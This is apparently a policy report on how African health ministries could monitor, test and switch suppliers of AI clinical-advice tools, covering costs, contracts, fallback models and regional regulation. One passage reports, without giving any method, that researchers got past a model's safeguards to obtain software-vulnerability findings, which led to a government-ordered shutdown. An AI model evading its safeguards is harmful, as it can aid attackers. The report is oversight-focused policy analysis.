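The test before a version change is more efficient because both versions get the same cases, so a difference can't come from one of them having sicker patients. If the old version makes serious errors in 2% of cases, the new one makes them in 4%, and half of the old version's errors recur in the new one, about 780 cases would give 80% power to detect the difference. Two clinicians who each graded both sets of replies, at five minutes per reply, would need about 130 hours apiece, or a little over three working weeks. Anthropic's 60 days would be long enough if the cases and clinicians were ready when the notice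 arrived, but the two weeks Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon would not.

### What drug safety reporting and routine data suggest

Most African ministries already monitor drugs in a way that looks similar. Nurses and doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient report it to a national centre, which passes the report to a global database set up by WHO. By September 2015, African countries had sent 103,499 reports, less than 1% of the total, although the continent had about 16% of the world's people (Ampadu et al., 2016).

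Reporting is poor in rich countries as well. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies, and in the median study 94% of reactions went unreported. If a clinic tool were used in 10,000 consultations a month and made serious errors in 2% of them, nurses reporting at that rate would report 12 of the 200 errors. If the error rate doubled, the ministry would get 24 reports, but it would also get 24 if a training day persuaded nurses to report twice as often, so it couldn't tell from the reports whether the tool was getting worse. The reports are still worth collecting because they can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

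AI errors will probably go unreported even more often than drug reactions. A nurse can see a rash that appears after an injection. But if she follows bad advice from a model, it is usually because she didn't recognise it as bad, and the child who needed a referral may never come back to her clinic.

Routine data checks are the other precedent. Mate and colleagues (2009) examined data on preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, from 316 clinics and hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Half of the figures that should have been in the system were there, and only 13% were within a tenth of the true value. Mphatswe and colleagues (2012) then tested training, monthly data reviews and regular audits in the same province. Together these raised the share of accurate figures from 37% to 65%, but about a third were still wrong.

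Those studies are old and come from one province, and electronic records have removed some of the copying that caused mistakes. But the studies still suggest that a ministry shouldn't base its monitoring on forms that busy nurses fill in. A log that the software writes during the consultation adds no work for the nurses, and a small central team can read a sample of it. However, the log records what the nurse typed, which may not be what she did. Phoning some of the sampled patients two weeks later, as the Kenyan researchers did, would provide some of the missing information.

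### What the rules require

WHO published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, its term for general-purpose models that can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO asks governments to assign a regulatory agency to assess and approve these models for health care. It also recommends that independent third parties carry out mandatory audits and impact assessments once a model is in use on a large scale, and that governments publish the results, broken down by type of user, for example by age or disability.

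WHO asks developers to involve health workers and patients from the early stages of design. It also asks them to build models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy those tasks need, and to be able to predict secondary effects. These requirements suit a clinic tool much better than the model it runs on. OpenAI did not design GPT-4o to check malaria treatment in Nairobi, and Penda's instructions gave it a defined task. In practice, much of the responsibility falls on the integrator, which is often the smallest organisation involved.

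The guidance is not law, and national rules that would enforce it are scarce. South Africa's medicines regulator set out in 2025 how its requirements for medical devices apply to products that use AI. Those requirements include reporting serious incidents, so they could support the kind of monitoring described here. But they apply only to products that count as medical devices. Where a regulator declines to cover a clinic tool, as Kenya's did, the ministry has to put the log, the incident reports and notice of every change into its own agreement with the integrator. (How far national regulators could take over this work is a separate matter.)

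### Could the supplier do this more cheaply?

An integrator might well offer to do this monitoring instead of the ministry. It already holds the logs, and it could give officials a dashboard of alerts, errors and outages at almost no extra cost. It could also have an AI model grade every consultation in the country, whereas the ministry's doctors would read 1,140 a month. A ministry that can't fill its clinical posts would have good reason to consider this offer.

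Some of the supplier's monitoring is worth accepting. Counting outages doesn't require an independent doctor, and a supplier that wants its tool to succeed will find many faults before the ministry does.

Figures that require judgement are harder to trust, because a supplier whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to define "serious error" narrowly. Even an honest supplier's staff or AI grader may judge a tool more favourably than outside physicians do, as happened with AI Consult. An accurate dashboard could also mislead officials if it showed red alerts falling by a fifth and they assumed that care had improved.

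A ministry with very few doctors could combine the two by letting the supplier grade every consultation and having its own clinician review a random 100 each month. The review takes about eight hours. Suppose the dashboard reports serious errors in 0.5% of consultations. If that is right, the clinician has about a 1% chance of finding three or more among the 100. If the true rate is 4%, the chance is 77%. A sample of 100 is far too small to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, but it can show that a dashboard is badly wrong. The ministry has to draw the sample itself, from the full log, because a supplier that chooses the cases can leave out the worst ones.

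## Can a ministry leave the supplier?

Suppose monitoring shows that the nurse's tool has become less safe, and the integrator can't fix it. The ministry could keep the integrator and change the model, or look for a new integrator. Changing the model is easier, and a developer may manage it in an afternoon. But nobody would have tested the changed tool on the ministry's patients, and testing it properly takes much longer.

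### What moves easily and what doesn't

The code that calls the model is the easiest part to move, because the labs' interfaces differ mostly in details such as the names of settings. A ministry can also keep the model and change the seller. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows that customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Changing sellers helps in a billing dispute, but not if Anthropic withdraws the model everywhere.

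The integrator's instructions are text, so they are easy to transfer too, but they may not work as well with another model. With the wording Penda settled on for AI Consult, a different model might raise twice as many red alerts, or half as many. Test cases remain just as useful with a new model, because they describe patients and national guidelines rather than any particular model. A ministry that owns a good set of them can compare a new supplier with the old one in weeks.

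Some integrators also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as several thousand consultations in Kinyarwanda. If the model belongs to a lab like OpenAI, the customer can't move the tuned version off the lab's computers. OpenAI has stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, existing customers can keep training for the coming months, but they can use their tuned versions only until OpenAI deprecates the underlying models. The ministry can keep the training examples and reuse them elsewhere. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it can also keep the tuned version.

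If the ministry takes nightly copies of the log, it has most of the data it needs. Developers may also have stored other material with the lab for convenience, such as a searchable copy of the national guidelines. Loading the same documents into another system is simple, but that system's search may return different passages, which would change the advice.

The code that connects the tool to the medical record is the main obstacle to replacing an integrator. It selects the right fields, shows the reply at the right moment in the visit, and handles dropped connections. A new integrator that lacks this code, or the right to use it, has to write its own. If the old integrator also runs the server, the ministry may be unable to access it at all, as some Kenyan officials found with KenyaEMR.

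Staff habits take the longest to change. A nurse who has used one tool for a year has some idea of when to trust it. Its replacement may be just as accurate overall but make different mistakes, so for a while she will trust it when she shouldn't.

A change of model might therefore take about three months for one language, if nothing goes wrong. A developer would redirect the tool's calls to the new model on the first day, then spend two weeks adjusting the instructions until the tool gave about as many warnings as before. Two clinicians would grade a first batch of 300 cases within a week. If they found nothing dangerous, four clinicians could grade another 2,700 in about three weeks, with two of them reading each case. One district would then use the new version for a month while reviewers read its logs, after which nurses elsewhere would get half a day's training.

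### Are free credits a new kind of tied aid?

For decades after the Second World War, rich countries often gave "tied aid", which the recipient had to spend on the donor country's goods and services. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, argues that AI credits can have much the same effect without any such condition. The ministry develops its data systems, routines and skills around the free service, and each makes it a little harder to choose another supplier. George writes that aid institutions spent decades discouraging tied aid but have no comparable safeguards for help given as credits and proprietary AI.

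According to the OECD's *Untying ODA*, tying aid can lower the quality of projects and raise their cost by "as much as" 15 to 30%, which suggests an upper range rather than an average. *Strings still attached*, by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, puts the direct cost of tying in 2018 at between $2 billion and $7 billion. Eurodad's *Exposing Tied Aid* also objects to donors unofficially favouring their own firms, a practice closer to what George describes.

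All these figures are for government aid, and nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI credits. The 15 to 30% range is evidence that restricting a recipient's choice can be expensive, but not of how expensive it will be for Rwanda.

George acknowledges that free credits don't stop a ministry from using another model. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation also intend to release their African-language datasets to the public, which should make switching easier because rival labs could use them to improve their own models. But a ministry will still need the right to its own instructions and test cases, which nobody has promised to release.

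Competition has also been lowering prices. In August 2026 Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 by 50%, less than two weeks after OpenAI had cut some of its prices by up to 80% (The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*). Anthropic's most capable generally available model now costs 20% less than the version before it (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Labs publish one list price for everybody, so a ministry that can't switch suppliers still benefits when large companies threaten to switch. But introductory prices can be temporary, as the planned Sonnet increase shows, and a ministry shouldn't count on competition to cancel every increase.

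iAfrica reports that draft AI policies from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya identify dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. George is right about how dependence develops, but the credits probably contribute least to it. A ministry that paid full price from the first day would face the same retesting and retraining if it wanted to leave. The harm specific to credits is that they hide what the service costs.

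### The bill after the credits end

Labs charge by the token, a piece of a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose 1,000 clinics, the number Horizon1000 aims to reach, each see 40 patients a day on 300 days a year. That makes 12 million consultations a year. If each consultation requires 5,000 tokens of input, made up of notes, instructions and guidelines, and produces 1,000 tokens of output, the annual total is 60 billion input tokens and 12 billion output tokens.

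The table prices this at OpenAI's and Anthropic's current list prices. For open-weight models, it uses the prices that Doubleword, which runs such models for customers, lists in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* and on its page for the smaller V4 Flash.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Yearly bill | Per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $960,000 | 8 cents |
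| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $480,000 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $240,000 | 2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight, from Doubleword | $1.32 / $3.96 | $127,000 | 1.1 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $12,000 | 0.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, open-weight, from Doubleword | $0.09 / $0.18 | $7,600 | 0.06 cents |

The real bill could be much higher or lower. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and labs charge for it as output, as eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes. If a model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token reply, the top figure would rise from $960,000 to $2.4 million. Labs also give large discounts on text that a customer sends repeatedly. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens were the same instructions and guidelines each time, the $960,000 would fall to about $590,000. Labs also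 change how they split text into tokens, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, so the cost of processing the same note can change even if the listed price doesn't.

The price gap between models is far larger than the OECD's 30%. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as Sol, which is from the same lab. An integrator with free credits has little reason to find out whether Sol would do the job, and the ministry inherits the integrator's choice of model when the credits end.

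Even at $960,000, the model would cost only $960 a clinic, compared with Horizon1000's $50,000 a clinic, so it is unlikely to be what makes the service unaffordable. But $960,000 is still a lot for one budget line, and is close to what Kenya's health ministry needed for all its health information systems in 2025.

No published figures exist for the other costs of a programme this size, so these are rough assumptions. Three developers working for two months at $3,000 a month each would cost $18,000. Retesting in three languages would cost about $165,000 at the rate the Rwandan researchers paid senior doctors. Half a day's retraining for 4,000 nurses and clinical officers, at $20 each for time and travel, would cost $80,000. Changing the model once would therefore cost about $263,000. Support is a separate cost that hardly depends on the model. One support worker in each of 30 districts, at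 $10,000 a year each, would cost $300,000 a year.

Lock-in can be strongest for the cheapest services, because switching saves too little to cover its cost. Moving a clinic tool from Astra to DeepSeek V4 Pro would save $833,000 a year and pay for itself within four months, provided that V4 Pro passed the tests. Moving a tool from Claude Haiku to V4 Flash would save less than $5,000 a year, too little to justify the move on cost alone. Even if Anthropic multiplied Haiku's price by 20, adding $228,000 to the bill, the ministry would still spend less that year by staying.

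Labs weaken this lock-in when they retire their models, because a ministry then has to retest about once a year anyway. It can use that retest to compare suppliers. Running a rival's model through the first 300 cases at the same time would cost about $16,500 for three languages, and a ministry that does this every year can credibly threaten to leave.

### Terms that make leaving possible

An MOU probably gives a ministry none of the rights it would need. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic isn't binding, and Sofi notes in Tech Policy Press that this is normal for commercial technology partnerships. Under such an agreement, a ministry may have no enforceable right to notice, a price, or even the service itself. Some MOUs do have binding confidentiality clauses, which oblige the ministry to keep information confidential without giving it any rights in return.

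The ministry needs a binding contract, and the integrator is the likeliest party to sign one.

| Term | What to ask for | Who can promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Export format | All logs and records in a format other software can read, every month and within a week of any request | Integrator |
| Deletion | Written confirmation that every copy is gone within 30 days of exit, with a list of anything the law requires the supplier to keep | Integrator and lab |
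| Notice | Six months before a price rise or the end of a model, and any warning from the lab forwarded within a day | Integrator, and the lab if it agrees |
| Price cap | The price without credits, stated before the pilot, and a limit on yearly increases | Lab and integrator |
| Transition help | Six more months of service at the old price, and paid staff time to help the next supplier | Integrator |
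| Instructions and test sets | Ownership, or a permanent licence that lets a successor use them, including the code that connects to medical records | Integrator |
| Governing law | The country's own law, with disputes going to its courts or to arbitration | Integrator and lab |

A judgment from a court in Kigali is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Rwanda. Arbitration may be more useful against a foreign supplier, because most countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, but it can be expensive.

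An integrator whose contract with the lab gives it only 60 days' notice can't promise the ministry six months, but it can promise to keep a second model ready, which may be more useful. An integrator that runs out of money can't keep its promises, as Rwanda learned when Babyl collapsed, so the ministry should receive the exports and the code during the contract rather than at the end.

A small ministry may have too little bargaining power to get all of these terms. The donor has more because it pays the integrator. The Gates Foundation could make the terms a condition of its grants, which would cost it very little and fit its stated concern about lock-in.

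### When the supplier's government intervenes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

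According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and had got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic reports that several less capable models it tested could identify the same weaknesses. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026)). Whether a clinic in Africa could use the model therefore depended on an agreement between Anthropic and the US government.

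The shutdown probably affected few clinics, because the suspended models were only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, their flagship products can be suspended with little warning. But a nurse's tool can run on a smaller or older model, which is less likely to attract the same kind of order because the government was worried about the suspended model's ability to help hackers.

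When the model came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work and passes them to an older model. Within days some users reported worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The current version, Fable 5.2, also passes many biology questions to less capable models, though for API customers only if the integrator has set this up. A nurse asking about an unusual infection might therefore get a reply from a model her ministry never tested, or possibly none. After any interruption, the ministry should rerun its test cases before it turns the tool back on.

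No contract would have kept Fable 5 running, because a supplier has to obey its own government and most contracts excuse it for doing so. Buying the model through a cloud company wouldn't have helped, since the suspension also covered cloud access. A tool with a tested substitute model from another lab could have kept working.

### A substitute, and practice in using it

To switch to a substitute model, the integrator needs a layer of software between the clinic tool and the model. The tool sends every request to this layer in one format, and the layer translates it for whichever model is in use. Free versions exist, and adding one takes little work if the integrator does it at the start. The layer should switch only to models the ministry has approved, and it should log each switch. Otherwise an outage at the supplier could move clinics to an untested model without the ministry knowing.

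An essay from the Social Science Research Council advises African countries to spread their AI infrastructure partnerships across providers from different regions. Using two models equally would nearly double a ministry's testing, so keeping the second as a standby is more realistic. The standby needn't pass the full 3,000 test cases if clinics will use it for only a few weeks. A model that gives no dangerous replies in 300 cases could still give one in every 100, but that risk may be acceptable for a short period when the alternative is no tool. An American standby for an American model would have been enough in June 2026, but an order covering all American labs would make both unavailable.

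The last fallback is paper. A clinic can fairly easily do without a tool that only checks a nurse's plan, provided it has printed guidelines and dose tables and the nurse still knows how to use them. Giving up the tool would be much harder in the kind of clinic Bill Gates described, where patients consult an AI application first. A ministry that wants to be able to leave its supplier should be careful about which tasks it lets the tool take over completely.

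Once a year, the ministry should practise the full switch in one district. On a Friday evening, its technician shuts off the main model. Clinics work from paper on Monday and Tuesday, then use the standby for the rest of the week. The ministry warns them in advance and has experienced clinicians available by phone. It records how long the switch took, whether any records went missing, and whether the daily test cases produced the usual number of warnings. If the country has 30 districts of equal size, the standby would cost under $500 for those days, even at the highest prices in the table.

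A drill like this mostly finds dull problems, such as an expired password or an account that nobody has paid for. Usage limits are another likely problem. Anthropic sets lower limits for entry-level accounts, and a standby account that has spent very little may well be one. It would work in a developer's test but fail when 1,000 clinics started sending it 40,000 consultations a day.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

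An open-weight model suits this purpose because nobody can retire a downloaded copy. A test done in March still applies in December if the integrator has changed nothing else. The ministry can update the guidelines in the integrator's instructions without changing the model.

Open-weight models vary a good deal in quality, as the results for DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B in the Rwandan comparison show. Newer ones should do better, but nobody seems to have published a test of DeepSeek's V4 models on Rwandan cases. A ministry would have to run its own test, as it would for any other model.

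Hardware is the larger difficulty. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. Doubleword notes that it uses only 13 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast, but different tokens use different parameters, so all of them have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 284 gigabytes, which requires four high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. A server with eight such chips leaves room for many consultations at once. The 12 million consultations average about 1.4 a second over eight-hour working days. One server could probably keep up, but the ministry would need a second in case the first failed.

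Again using rough assumptions, two servers at $300,000 each, replaced after four years, cost $150,000 a year. Electricity and cooling might add $35,000, and three engineers at $25,000 each would add $75,000. The total is $260,000 a year, more than 30 times what Doubleword would charge to run the same model. A ministry would need at least about three engineers to cover nights, illness and resignations, and many ministries would struggle to hire and keep even one.

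So running a model on its own computers is a poor way for a ministry to save money, though it might still choose this to keep patients' data in the country. Most ministries could get much of the benefit by paying a company to host an open-weight model and keeping a copy of the parameters, which fit on an ordinary portable drive. If the host failed or raised its prices, another could run the same model. The ministry would have to check the host's handling of data as carefully as a lab's. It would also need a host whose service responds fast enough to use while a patient is waiting. Doubleword mainly handles jobs that can wait, and its immediate service has limited availability, so its prices are only a guide.

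Local computers don't remove the dependence on American companies either. According to ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage One Does Not*, the largest hardware purchase planned by a continental AI fund is 12,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the $720 million AI data centre that Cassava launched in South Africa in March 2026 also runs on Nvidia hardware. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, told reporters that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains" (iAfrica). But an order to stop selling chips works much more slowly than an order to switch off a model. A ministry couldn't replace or add servers, but those already in Kigali would keep working for several years.

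## What capacity does oversight need, and who could supply it?

A ministry could oversee a clinic tool if it had about four full-time staff, some part-time clinicians and the authority to stop its clinics using the tool. A national team of that size would cost roughly $205,000 a year, though the figure depends heavily on clinicians' pay.

### A minimum team

All the pay figures in this table are assumptions, because public pay scales for posts like these are hard to find and salaries differ a great deal between South Africa and Malawi.

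| Post or cost | Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety lead | Defines dangerous advice, runs the tests, reads serious incident reports, can switch the tool off | $40,000 |
| Software engineer | Checks what the tool sends to the lab, runs the daily test cases, restores backups, keeps the standby model working | $25,000 |
| Data analyst | Draws the random samples, tracks errors by district, language and age group | $20,000 |
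| Procurement lawyer, half-time | Negotiates the contract, watches notice periods, gets the supplier's accounts to an accountant | $15,000 |
| Data protection officer, half-time | Limits which patient details leave the country, handles complaints, deals with the regulator | $10,000 |
| Clinician reviewers, 2,640 hours at $20 | Grade the test cases and the monthly samples | $52,800 |
| Pensions, office and travel | 25% of the five salaries | $27,500 |
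| Equipment | Computers, storage for the logs, a test copy of the tool | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | **$205,300** |

The reviewers' hours cover one full test a year in three languages and a national sample every month. Their pay is the least certain part of the budget. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors about $110 an hour, assuming each answer takes five minutes. At that rate, the reviewers would cost about $290,000 and the whole team about $443,000.

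A ministry may be able to find reviewers without taking staff out of clinics. The International Council of Nurses (2026) told African health ministers in August that the region is short of 6.1 million health workers while 27% of its qualified health workers are unemployed. Unemployed clinicians could do much of the routine grading, while experienced doctors train them and settle disagreements.

Still, $205,000 is about what Kenya's ministry expected to pay 50 frontline health workers in 2025. The cost is also nearly fixed, so it comes to $205 per clinic for a country using the tool in 1,000 clinics, but $4,100 per clinic for a country using it in 50. Small countries and small pilots therefore have the most to gain from sharing the work.

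The analyst should also know how to run the daily test cases, because nobody else could if the team's only engineer left for a better-paid job with an integrator.

The team's strongest power is over public clinics, which the ministry can order to stop using a tool immediately. To do the same at private clinics like Penda's, it would need a licensing rule or a willing regulator. It has little power over a foreign lab beyond what their contract provides. The team also needs written authority to see the logs and the integrator's instructions, and to publish its results even when they are bad. A minister can grant most of this by letter, but Uganda's moratorium on new projects shows that a letter has little effect without staff to enforce it. The safety lead should report to the ministry's top civil servant, because the officials who negotiated the partnership will find it hardest to admit that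 it has gone wrong.

### What ministries have now

Nobody seems to have counted how many African health ministries employ people to do this oversight. The nearest figures cover plans and training. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the Framework for implementing the Global strategy* (2024) reports that 38 member states (81%) had a national digital health strategy, and that WHO trained 92 officials from four countries in digital health, telemedicine and AI in 2023. That average of 23 officials per country would be plenty if some of them now had oversight as their job, but training them doesn't mean their ministries created such jobs.

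Having a strategy is weak evidence of capacity as well. ICTworks' *Every African Country's National Digital Health Strategy in 2026* (2026) lists the policies of 54 countries, but its compiler could find no official document for some of them and asked readers to send one. In 2021, African health ministers set targets for 60% of countries to have mature digital health systems and 60% to have a way of training staff for them, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on utilizing eHealth solutions* (2023). Even if both targets were met, up to 80% of countries could still lack either mature systems or a way of training staff.

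Rwanda already has part of the team. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* describes a health ministry with a chief digital officer and its own developers and trainers. The ministry's medical record system, eBuzima, runs in about 70% of the country's roughly 500 health centres. These centres all use one centrally managed version, so the ministry could add a log or an off switch for all of them at once. A research team inside the ministry also visits clinics and tracks faults centrally, which is close to what incident reporting requires. But Resolve to Save Lives, a foreign non-profit, set up and oversees the research team, so the ministry could lose it as other countries lost their American-funded DHIS2 staff.

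Kenya has a Digital Health Agency and a national strategy for AI in health. In November 2026 the senior official for medical services, Ouma Oluga, met Anne Stake, who leads Anthropic's global health team. According to the Ministry of Health's announcement, *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery*, they discussed using AI in clinical decisions, diagnosis and disease surveillance, and the need to follow the strategy's principles on data sovereignty, security and responsible use. The announcement doesn't name anyone who would test the models.

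### What to keep and what to share

The ministry has to keep three tasks: deciding whether clinics use the tool, holding the data, and switching the tool off. It answers to patients for the first two. It needs to keep the third because a regional committee might take weeks to meet, and a tool that recommends overdoses has to be switched off the same day.

Neighbouring countries can share test cases, contract templates and much of the technical evaluation. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all wanted to test the same tool in Swahili, three separate tests of 3,000 cases, with two clinicians grading each case, would take 1,500 hours of clinicians' time. One shared test, plus 300 extra cases from each country, would take 650. Clinicians would still have to check the reference answers against each country's guidelines. More people would also handle the shared cases, making a leak to the supplier more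 likely, so each country should keep its own 300 cases private.

Sharing contracts saves lawyers' time and may also give ministries more bargaining power. A lab can refuse one small ministry that asks for six months' notice more easily than ten ministries that send it the same clause. African governments already buy medicines jointly. In November, five southern African countries joined a regional purchasing scheme that is estimated to save $200 million, according to allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026).

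A ministry has to rely on specialists such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute to study a model's internals, including its parameters and hidden reasoning. It needs someone who can read their reports and notice what the lab didn't let the specialists see. This review might take the safety lead and the engineer a few days a year.

### Who could do the shared work?

No African institution seems to offer ministries a shared testing service for frontier models yet, but several could supply parts of one.

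Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, is probably best placed to write the contract templates. In November it launched a group of lawyers, academics and health officials to help countries remove legal obstacles to handling health emergencies (allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Health Law and Preparedness Consortium* (2026)). A similar group could draft terms for AI suppliers. Africa CDC also led work on a common framework for governing health data, which member states validated in October. The African Union is expected to consider it in 2027, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), and countries would then have to implement it themselves.

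Africa CDC is a less obvious choice to run the tests. It promotes AI in health, and its plans for primary care include a central data repository with an AI layer called OKAPI (allAfrica's *Primary Healthcare Digital Transformation Gains AU and Partner Support*). It could still test other organizations' AI fairly, but ministries would have to trust it to be as strict with a tool it had encouraged them to adopt as with any other. It is also managing a large Ebola outbreak.

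The African Medicines Agency (AMA) has a better mandate for testing. The African Union created it by treaty in 2019, and it has operated since October 2025 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). In October 2026 it set up seven expert committees, including one on medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). A clinic tool built on a frontier model could fall within that committee's remit. The agency also has a new training hub that will arrange mentoring and placements for regulators' staff. But it has operated for barely a year, and 21 of the African Union's 55 members have not ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026).

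WHO's Africa office mostly advises and trains. It is helping Ghana add AI to its digital health strategy (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence*). A WHO delegation has also discussed a partnership with Ethiopia's national AI institute, but the two had signed nothing by late October (Whitehead, 2026, *WHO Explores AI-for-Health Partnership With Ethiopia’s AI Institute*). The institute might supply engineers for shared evaluations, but it would need clinicians to judge the models' replies.

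Universities could supply the clinicians. A medical school has doctors who know the national guidelines, students who can learn to grade a model's answers, and staff who regularly publish research. But medical schools tend to work to research-grant timelines, so a ministry would need a contract requiring results within, say, six weeks of a lab giving notice that it will retire a model.

Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025, is the most promising national body. Its AI lab lists "validation and evaluation" as one of its four areas of work (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre*, 2026). More than 15 other countries are working on similar centres, Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, who chairs the Africa HealthTech Summit, told The New Times (allAfrica, *Africa Must Build Ai, Unlock Financing and Scale Health Innovation*, 2026). A network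 of such centres could share test cases and repeat one another's tests. But the Rwandan lab also develops AI tools for medical decisions, so its evaluators may work alongside the people whose tools they judge. The lab doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of a frontier model.

### Relying on another country's regulator

National medicines regulators have more legal power than any of these bodies, but most are weak. WHO grades them from level 1, where only some elements of a regulatory system exist, to level 4, and calls level 3 stable and well-functioning. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (July 2025) put seven of the region's 47 regulators at level 3: those of Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Ethiopia's was at level 2, 37 were at level 1, and two had no data. By October 2026, WHO's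 director-general counted ten at level 3 across Africa.

About 85% of the region's countries had a regulator with authority over medical devices in 2025, up from 51% in 2021. That authority covers a clinic tool only if the regulator treats the tool as a device, and Kenya's regulator declined to do so for AI Consult. WHO also lists limited capacity to regulate innovative products among the region's problems, and even a level 3 regulator may never have tested software.

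Weaker regulators often cope through reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment but making their own decision. In East Africa, experts from several countries assess a medicine together, and each national regulator then decides whether to approve it. The median time for these joint assessments fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to a review that allAfrica cites. These figures don't show whether the assessments also got better.

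The African Union's development agency has been trying the same approach for the whole continent since November 2023, using a panel of assessors from several countries (DIA Global Forum, *Around the Globe*). The panel has approved its first five products, including vaccines and cancer drugs (CRTV, *Africa Approves First Continental Medicines to Tackle Delays, Boost Access*). The agency is also working on a similar procedure for diagnostic tests, which builds on emergency approvals of mpox tests (Moeti, 2025, *The African Continental Listing Procedure of in-vitro diagnostics*).

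In February 2025 the seven level 3 African medicines regulators signed an agreement to rely on one another's work (Ghana News Agency, *Africa’s leading medicines regulatory authorities sign MoU to foster reliance*, 2025). SAHPRA, the South African regulator, says reliance can also be one-way, so a country with few assessors can use a stronger regulator's findings without offering any in return.

Horizon1000 would be a good first AI programme to assess under this agreement. Regulators in three of its four named countries (Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria) have signed the agreement. They could assess the programme's tools together, and Kenya, the fourth country, could use their report.

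But reliance works less well for clinical AI than for medicines. A tablet is the same in Accra and Kigali, while a clinic tool may have different instructions, languages and guidelines in each country. Rwanda could rely on Ghana's findings about where the data goes, how the lab handles it, and how the model performs in English. It would still have to test the Kinyarwanda version and watch what its nurses do with the advice. Bad results carry over better than good ones. If a model recommends a fatal dose in Ghana, Rwanda has reason to worry about it too, but a clean test in Ghana is much weaker evidence that the model is safe in Rwanda.

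Time is the other limit. A 259-day joint assessment that began on the day Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out would have taken up more than half of the model's 14-month lifespan. Assessors would need to finish in weeks, which they could do only if the cases and graders were ready in advance. WHO's Africa office reports that regional assessments of medicines have been irregular because they depend on donors' money. Such irregularity would be a bigger problem for AI tools than for medicines, because a tool could change models twice between meetings.

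### Should clinics wait?

Bill Gates argues that waiting is the greater danger. He said in Rwanda in July 2026 that if things took their normal course, AI would go to rich countries first, which would be "a great injustice" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). He said Africa has the world's most overloaded health workers, and predicted that tools to help them would save "many, many lives". Nsengimana also thinks Africa is adopting AI too slowly. He told The New Times that he doesn't dismiss safety concerns, but doesn't think they should stop Africans from building.

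The shortage of health workers makes this a serious argument. A nurse who sees 40 patients a day has little time to look anything up, and there may be no doctor to ask. But the 27% unemployment rate suggests that part of the shortage comes from a lack of money to hire people, which an AI tool doesn't solve. Gates's prediction about lives also goes beyond the best evidence so far, because the Kenyan trial was too small to show any effect on deaths.

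That trial allows a rough estimate of the harm a delay might cause. About 2% of patients had a treatment failure, and the adjusted results suggest that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. Suppose this estimate is right and applies to 1,000 public clinics with 12 million consultations a year in total. Holding the tool back from all of them for three months would then lead to about 13,800 preventable treatment failures. In most of these cases, the patient would come back still feeling ill rather than die. The trial's results are also compatible with the tool raising the odds of failure by 8%, in which case using it for the same three months would cause about 4,800 extra failures.

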